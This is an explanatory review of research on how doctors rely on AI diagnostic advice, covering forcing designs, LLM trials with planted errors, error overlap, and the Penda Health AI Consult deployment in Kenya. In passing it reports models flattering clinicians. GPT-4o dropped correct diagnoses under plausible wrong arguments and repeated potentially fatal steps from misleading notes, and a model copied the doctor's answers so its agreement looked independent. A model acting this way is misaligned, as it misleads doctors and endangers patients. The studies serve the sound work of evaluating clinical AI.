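*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions on 199 online workers. In one, participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their minds. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

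The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement, so the task was non-medical, as it was for Behzad's participants. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

| | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
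| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, although people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* likewise notes that forcing made people rely less on both correct and incorrect predictions.

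Whether forcing helps therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. In the formula for the combined accuracy of clinician and AI, forcing raised r from 0.08 to 0.27 and lowered a from 0.72 to 0.67. With these values, forcing helps when the AI's accuracy is below about 79% and hurts when it is above. The exact threshold is very uncertain because it comes from small differences between averages, but the direction makes sense, since making people doubt the advice does more harm when the advice is right more often.

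Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to give worse ratings to the designs with which they over-relied least. The differences were modest. On a five-point scale, they rated the complexity of the forcing designs 2.95, compared with 2.64 for the simple explanations. Buçinca's team also worried that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly at giving the complete answer, including the best replacement. People who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't gained about equally at finding the right ingredient.

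Forcing has done worse in the one clinical decision for which *AI Watchdog* reports a test. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people decided whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence, especially among those who least enjoy effortful thinking. An assessment of violence risk is much harder to check than a plate of food, and making people pause doesn't help if they have no better way to judge the case afterwards.

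Forcing also takes too much time for much of hospital work. UCSF's doctors were getting 30,000 drug alerts a month at the time of the Garcia overdose, and a 30-second wait on each would have taken 250 hours a month. In the German screening study, radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on a mammogram without an AI opinion, so the same wait would double their reading time. Clinicians under that much time pressure would find ways around the forcing, for example by entering any diagnosis just to get to the advice.

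The German safety net was a less burdensome form of forcing because it interrupted radiologists on so few mammograms. But it catches only the radiologist's mistakes. When the AI misses a cancer, no alert appears, so detection depends on how carefully the radiologist first read the mammogram.

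## Chatbot advice on diagnosis: the Lahore trials and their critics

Advice from a chatbot takes longer to check than a mark on an image, because it comes as several possible diagnoses with paragraphs of reasons. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes. Physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. They scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

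The scores mostly reflect written reasoning. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. Of the 19 available points, 12 were for the findings and only 2 for the final diagnosis. A chatbot that writes down every relevant finding will therefore score well, while a hurried doctor who reaches the same diagnosis may lose points.

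The model's lead is also uncertain. The researchers ran GPT-4 on the cases three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. It scored 16 points higher than physicians without access to it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. Five of the 25 physicians who had access to GPT-4 had never used it before.

### Planted errors in Lahore

Training might help doctors get more out of a chatbot. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) gave physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of training, including how to recognise when the AI is wrong. In a trial with 58 of these physicians, those using GPT-4o scored 71% and those using conventional online resources scored 43%, according to LUMS. The 28-point gain is far larger than the 2-point gain in Goh's trial. But the Lahore trial had no untrained group, and doctors who score 43% without the chatbot have more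 room to improve than those in Goh's trial, who scored 74% without it.

The team then tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in the journal NEJM AI, describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, they planned to make the errors subtle but clinically significant, and ones that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

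| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

A top diagnosis that was reasonable but not the best earned half marks, according to *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), so the second row is not simply the share of correct answers.

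The averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because three of the second group's six cases had none. If both groups did equally well on those three, the 14-point gap came entirely from the three flawed cases, where it would have been 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the other participants, they lowered the scores of physicians who did consult it by about 40 points on the flawed cases.

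Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from being misled by wrong advice. It may still have helped, since an untrained group might have done even worse.

### The comparison groups that were missing

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. The same mistake in a colleague's referral letter might mislead a doctor just as much. The experiment in Sánchez's review offers some support for this objection, because wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

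To settle the dispute, the trial would need a group that saw the same flawed recommendations attributed to a senior colleague. If that group's diagnostic performance fell as much as the ChatGPT group's, automation would not explain the effect. A group with no recommendations would be even more useful to a hospital, because it would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

The published scores don't establish whether flawed advice was worse for physicians than no advice. Doubling the adjusted gap gives a score of roughly 57% on the flawed cases, higher than the 43% that physicians without AI scored in the earlier Lahore trial. This comparison is loose because the cases and the doctors may have differed. But flawed recommendations can still contain useful findings and sensible next steps, so these physicians may have done better with them than they would have alone.

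The result matters even if a colleague's letter would have caused the same mistake. The patient is still misdiagnosed, and one chatbot can repeat an error to thousands of doctors.

Asking physicians for their own answer first solves part of the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions unaided, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

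When physicians were right and the LLM was wrong, the physicians kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). They gave it up in the other 17, and in 15 of those they thought a cited source supported the LLM. Some might have changed their minds on a second look even without the LLM's advice, but this is better evidence than the Lahore trial that wrong advice can overturn a correct judgement.

### When doctor and chatbot make the same mistakes

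Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that the right response to such results depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate, and on whether their errors overlap. They use those two questions to divide diagnostic work into four zones.

| | Errors mostly differ | Errors mostly coincide |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate | Doctor can rescue some cases, but should usually defer | Doctor's review adds little and may lower accuracy |
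| Doctor more accurate | AI is useful as a second reader | AI adds little, and its agreement is false reassurance |

Telling doctors to be more sceptical makes sense for the cases in the bottom row, but in the top row it could lead to fewer correct diagnoses. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give a worked example that shows why overlap matters. A hospital has doctors and a model diagnose the same 1,000 cases separately:

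| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

The doctors make 95 errors and the model makes 75. They disagree in 140 cases. If the doctors saw the model's answers and always chose correctly between those and their own, only the 15 shared errors would remain. To beat the model alone, the doctors have to choose correctly in more than 80 (57%) of the 140 disagreements.

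If both are as accurate as before but share 60 errors, they disagree in only 50 cases, and the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 35 of them (70%) to beat the model. Even perfect choices would prevent only 15 of the model's 75 errors. A hospital that knew only the two accuracy figures could not tell which situation it was in.

Some overlap in errors is likely because hard cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. In their example, errors coincide in 15 of 1,000 cases, about twice the 7 expected if the errors were independent (9.5% × 7.5% × 1,000).

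They want hospitals to measure overlap before adopting a model, and suggest rejecting it if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors. This would be very hard. At the error rates in the example, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Few hospitals can afford to have experts establish the right diagnosis in 20,000 cases.

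### A voice assistant with hidden advice

A Spanish simulation gives a rare measurement of shared error. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and updates a list of likely diagnoses on the doctor's screen. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. The doctors could see the assistant's advice in 140 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background, so the researchers knew what it would have advised.

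When the assistant's advice was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the advice was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. After adjustment, showing the advice raised agreement with its mistakes by 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37. Over-reliance may therefore explain less than a third of the 57%, and possibly none of it, since the interval includes zero.

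The assistant seemed to help doctors reach the right diagnosis. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant's advice and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was also right more often with the advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the advice took about 35 seconds longer.

This comparison gives the assistant an advantage. The doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, although doctors normally can. GPT-4o also played the patients as well as generating much of the advice, and it may describe symptoms in a way that is easy for it to interpret. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the study's listed affiliations.

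The benefit appeared concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, while in the easiest quarter it fell by 8. But Cusacovich and colleagues judged difficulty by how often doctors without the advice had failed, and each case had only about three such attempts. Some of the "hard" cases probably looked hard only because those doctors had been unlucky, which exaggerates the gain. Yu's team found the same problem in the chest X-ray data.

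### A traffic light for wrong answers

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested a way to help doctors spot wrong advice. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups, and each physician worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, the recommendations for three vignettes contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

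The rating is the average of three LLMs' confidence scores for the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light turns red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. The three planned LLMs were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was also the model that gave the recommendation.

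The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. The light probably accounted for most of the effect, since such figures made little difference in Behzad's experiment.

Averaging can hide a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and two checkers rate a wrong recommendation at 98% and 95%. If the third rates it at 80%, the average is 91% and the light is orange. The light turns red only if the third rating is below 77%.

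A bigger problem is that the researchers planted the errors themselves. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the same model is poor at detecting it, and the other two models may have learned the same mistake from similar text. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. None of the checkers made the planted errors, so the light probably worked better in the trial than it would on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

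An invented example shows how shared errors could make the light harmful. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 100 cases, and doctors catch 40 of these mistakes without a light. With the light, they catch 80% of the mistakes marked red but only 20% of the others, because a green or orange light reassures them. If the checkers miss 40 of the 100 mistakes, doctors catch 48 + 8 = 56, which is more than they would without the light. If the checkers miss 80, doctors catch only 16 + 16 = 32. The light helps only if the checkers miss fewer than 67 mistakes.

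A hospital could estimate the real figure by running the checkers on mistakes the chatbot has made. When doctor and model disagree, Amoei's team would rather bring in a second clinician, who is slower and more expensive but less likely to miss what the model misses.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

The mammography studies suggest that doctors should make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. Researchers at Columbia University similarly report that even physicians deferred more to LLMs when they saw the recommendation before forming their own judgement.

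*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy American physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, and criticise both. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one order or the other. In one, physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case and could revise them.

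The AI-first group scored 85% and the clinician-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinician-first group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis, and the AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

That result fits the top row of the table of zones. The AI was more accurate than the doctors and its advice contained no planted errors, so deferring to it usually helped. With a less accurate AI, assessing the case first could protect doctors from its mistakes. Even with this AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 clinician-first cases after the doctor saw its analysis, though they rose in 52.

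The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh's trial, where GPT-4 made almost no difference. Everett's team credits the new design for the improvement. That may be largely right, but participants also had to paste in the whole case, so the AI always had all the facts, and fewer participants were new to generative AI. Part of the clinician-first gain may have come from clinicians taking a second look.

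A serious flaw in the clinician-first workflow was that the AI was given the doctor's answers and tended to copy them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for independent agreement, just as a doctor who ordered antibiotics could take a rising score from Epic's first sepsis model as confirmation.

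The workflow could avoid this without giving up the doctor's first judgement. The doctor would record an answer, the software would send the model only the facts of the case, and both answers would then appear together.

### How doctors mislead the model

Follow-up work measured how much a doctor's opinion can change a model's answers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine to 8 models, in 21 configurations. Each model first received the case alone, then with expert notes that included the correct diagnosis in a list of possibilities, or with misleading notes that left it out. They instructed each model to do its own analysis.

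Expert notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to list the right diagnosis, though a model could achieve this just by copying from them. The misleading notes lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 for GPT-4o, the model used in the first two Lahore trials and in the Spanish assistant. Gemini 3 Pro was the most resistant, and its accuracy barely fell. Doctors who haven't thought of the right diagnosis most need a second opinion, but they may get a worse one if they share their reasoning.

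The misleading notes also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's runs cut the average across all the models from 32% to 5%. This also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested, and requires running the model many times for each question.

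Doctors can't reliably find out whether a model's diagnosis is right by arguing with it. When GPT-4o had the wrong diagnosis, it changed its answer in response to every correct argument, but when it had the right one, it did so for 97% of plausible wrong arguments. A doctor who persuades it therefore learns almost nothing about which diagnosis is correct. The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering accepted only 6% to 7% of the wrong arguments, but they also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct ones, so a doctor who has noticed a real mistake may not be able to persuade them to correct it.

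Adding an admission of doubt to the doctor's notes helped more. Lopez and colleagues tested three models with a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" placed before the notes. The models regained most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes, and they still benefited from expert notes. Doctors who are confidently wrong would have no reason to write such a statement themselves, but an interface could add it automatically.

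It did less against the most dangerous suggestions. With misleading notes alone, GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. With the statement of doubt, a warning that the doctor was inexperienced, or both, the figure ranged from 37% to 52%.

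## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: correct warnings not followed

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its staff an LLM tool called AI Consult, but clinicians who were confidently wrong seldom asked it for a second opinion. Penda then rebuilt the tool to check every visit automatically. Physicians later reviewed 1,000 of the new version's most serious warnings and judged about 92% of them sound, but clinicians had fully followed only about a fifth.

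Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a supervised internship. Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on.

### A button that clinicians had to press

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, was a button in the patient's record. Pressing it sent the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, put its use at about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found lower use in the logs, rising from 4% to 47% of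 visits over eight months of 2024, though it may have kept rising after that.

Clinicians told Obong'o's team that they pressed the button mainly for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This saves time, but it means the tool can't catch a mistake that the clinician doesn't suspect.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked AI Consult for advice. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the notes. The clinician's original notes contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and the advice helped to reduce or remove it in 118 (22%). The model gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes.

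Clinicians therefore seem to have taken bad advice much more readily than good advice, but the two percentages may partly reflect how rarely they changed anything. The team's audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician who left that treatment in place would count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas adopting good advice about a safety problem required a change.

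Some of the model's mistakes came from missing local context. It interpreted "FGC", which the clinicians used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without accounting for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Clinicians said that advice poorly suited to their clinics lowered their confidence in the tool.

### A traffic light in the background

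The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can click or ignore. Red is an alert that interrupts the clinician, who can acknowledge it without changing anything.

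Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but she got a yellow warning to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a whooshing sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. With the old version, she would have had no reason to press the button.

Korom and colleagues describe Penda's design choices, several of which affect whether clinicians keep reading the alerts. Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and changing it was awkward. If the check runs too early, the software flags as missing things the clinician was about to write. As a compromise, Penda ran the check when the clinician left a field, which works only if clinicians write their notes during the visit. Some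 wrote them later, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine.

Testing also revealed a fault that caused repeated pop-ups. If a red alert about an earlier step appeared while a clinician was typing, the software treated the click to acknowledge it as a sign that the current field was finished. It then checked the half-written notes, which could set off another red alert. Penda fixed this before the launch. Otherwise, clinicians might have learned within a few days to dismiss red alerts without reading them.

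Penda set the thresholds by giving the model written definitions and examples of each alert colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts too often. Those alerts were reasonable in principle, but satisfying them all would have required far longer notes than Penda's clinicians normally write, so Penda relaxed the standard. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also stopped flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Both changes removed alerts that clinicians would soon have learned to dismiss.

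Red alerts were still common. Penda ran the software silently for clinicians who did not have the tool, and 45% to 50% of their visits would have started with a red alert. By comparison, the German mammography safety net interrupted radiologists on fewer than 1% of mammograms.

Speed matters because a late warning interrupts the clinician's next task. The tool slowed down badly when many clinicians began using it at once, and Penda had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. For the same reason, Penda preferred a fast model to one that reasons at length.

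Without the green tick, a blank screen could mean either that all was well or that the model was still working, so clinicians waited. The tick solved that problem, but it can also reassure them too much. The table shows how often physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits found errors in each part of a visit, grouped by that part's final colour.

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
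|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours are informative, but a third of treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error. The colour didn't help identify errors in the choice of tests, which reviewers found in 31% of green cases and 29% of red ones.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study by Korom and colleagues covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

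From March onwards, reviewers found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Those error rates depend heavily on which physicians judged the visits. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether the treatment contained an error (kappa 0.22). This disagreement can't explain the difference between the groups, because the physicians didn't know which group a visit came from.

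A more serious concern is that the reviewers rated only what the clinician had written. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors in history-taking, where fuller notes matter most, fell by 32%, far more than any other kind. A clinician who had always asked the right questions but began writing down the answers would appear to have improved. Some of the improvement is probably real, since reviewers also found fewer wrong medicines with the tool, but it is hard to tell how much.

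Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable sign of good care. Those whose medicines the reviewers considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted.

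The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. A clinician seeing patients back to back for eight hours would treat about 29 instead of 37.

OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda. The randomisation and blind ratings offer some protection against bias but don't solve the problem of longer notes.

### Why visits stayed "in red"

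Penda tracked whether clinicians acted on the alerts using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part was still red at its last check. If a clinician changes the plan after a red alert, the software checks again and will probably return yellow or green. The software also ran silently for the control group, so Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians who saw no warnings.

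At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found most were good. OpenAI says clinicians often ignored them because they didn't realise how important the alerts were. The software was also slow and did not always display its alerts, and some clinicians were still writing their notes after the patient had left.

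The rate can't show which of these causes applies. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Training might have helped if the clinician saw the alerts and dismissed them, but only better software could have helped if they never appeared on the screen.

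In March, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached clinicians individually. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and showed them which tenth of their peer group they ranked in. Many were surprised by their ranking. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

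Korom's team gives the campaign much of the credit. It probably deserves some, but Penda had made the software faster and more reliable shortly before, so the study can't separate their effects. The tenth of clinicians with the highest rates improved at first but then slipped back.

### Rewarding clinicians for clearing alerts

Ranking clinicians by how often they leave visits in red could encourage over-reliance, because every unresolved alert counts as a failure, even when the clinician is right. One clinician complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician in that position can protect their ranking by prescribing tablets instead, even though the patient will vomit them up.

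The study's figures suggest that many unresolved alerts were not failures. Reviewers found no treatment error in 32% of the visits left in red for treatment, and no diagnostic error in 54% of those left in red for diagnosis. Some of these clinicians may have had good reasons to ignore the alert. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool were leaving no visits in red. Physicians later judged about 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who clears every alert will eventually follow some bad advice.

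Clinicians can also clear an alert by writing notes that the model will accept. The share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and hardly changed in the control group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the alerts, which would be the opposite of the deskilling that some researchers fear. But the clinicians may have been learning medicine, learning to write notes that GPT-4o wouldn't flag, or both. When GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model rated the notes, their ratings showed a fall in treatment errors of 19% to 22%, larger than the fall in the physicians' ratings. Korom's team acknowledges that this may be because clinicians had been writing for a similar model.

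In Penda's defence, the reduction in treatment errors was larger during the campaign (13%) than in the first month, before it began (4%), though the confidence intervals overlap. Two in five visits were left in red, so under-reliance was the bigger problem and some pressure to read the alerts was reasonable. None of the 12 patient-safety reports filed during the study involved harm caused by the tool's advice, but an unnecessary drug that does no obvious damage would rarely lead to a report.

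A fairer score would be based on a senior clinician's review of a sample of each officer's red alerts, with equal credit for rejecting a bad alert and acting on a good one. This takes more work than reading a number off a dashboard, but it wouldn't penalise the clinician who gave the injection.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system without it. They added no incentives to follow the advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

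Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI Consult group (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower in the AI Consult group (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likeliest reason is that the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics do worse whoever treats them, the group with more patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result:

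| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Total | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to clinic A. The trial's adjustment accounts for differences between clinics. It also accounts for differences between individual officers, so a few officers with unusually many failures could have contributed to the reversal.

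The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Someone who read both might not realise that they describe the same result.

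The team designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The control group may also have performed unusually well. The trial started four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics, so many officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect on clinicians who have never used it.

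As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate when the officer had the tool. But officers with the tool did no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs or treating high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

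### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's review panel of six experienced Kenyan family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. Adherence varied with the quality of the advice, according to counts from the trial's flow diagram.

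| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they rejected unsafe advice nearly twice as often as sound advice. But they were just as likely to fully follow unsafe advice as sound advice, and they acted at least partly on 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts. These rates are rough because there were so few unsafe alerts.

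Under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. Clinicians completely ignored about eight sound alerts for every unsafe one they acted on, partly because there were few unsafe alerts. If the model were wrong more often and clinicians responded to alerts in the same way, the ratio would be much lower.

The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, but in 487 of those 716 cases the clinician had followed part of the advice. A red alert often contains several recommendations. In one example that OpenAI published, the alert recommended adding anaemia to the diagnosis and treatment plan, looking for its cause and considering more tests. A clinician who did only the most important of these might count as having partly followed the advice. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who took part of the AI's advice sometimes did better than if they had taken all of it, although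 the advice there was much worse.

The clearer failures are the 232 alerts that clinicians did not follow at all. The panel considered only 18 of those decisions (8%) justified. At Nanji's hospital, reviewers judged about 60% of drug alert overrides appropriate. Removing useless alerts, the usual remedy when clinicians ignore drug alerts, would help much less with AI Consult because most of its ignored red alerts were sound.

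Correct advice isn't always useful, however. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations help her about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. A reminder to record something she already knows, or to order a test that won't change the treatment, could pass the panel's review and still not be worth interrupting her for. With a red alert in nearly half of visits, clinicians may only glance at each one. Listing the recommendation most likely to prevent harm first in each alert might help more than making the model more accurate.

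Clinicians also spent little extra time on the advice in the trial. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas the tool had added more than three minutes during Penda's earlier campaign. The two studies may have measured time differently, but the contrast suggests that clinicians engaged less with the alerts when they weren't actively encouraged to.

### Emergency doctors who stopped opening the tool

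A tool that clinicians have to open depends even more on their having spare time and energy. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several LLMs, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two units, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% of cases over the study.

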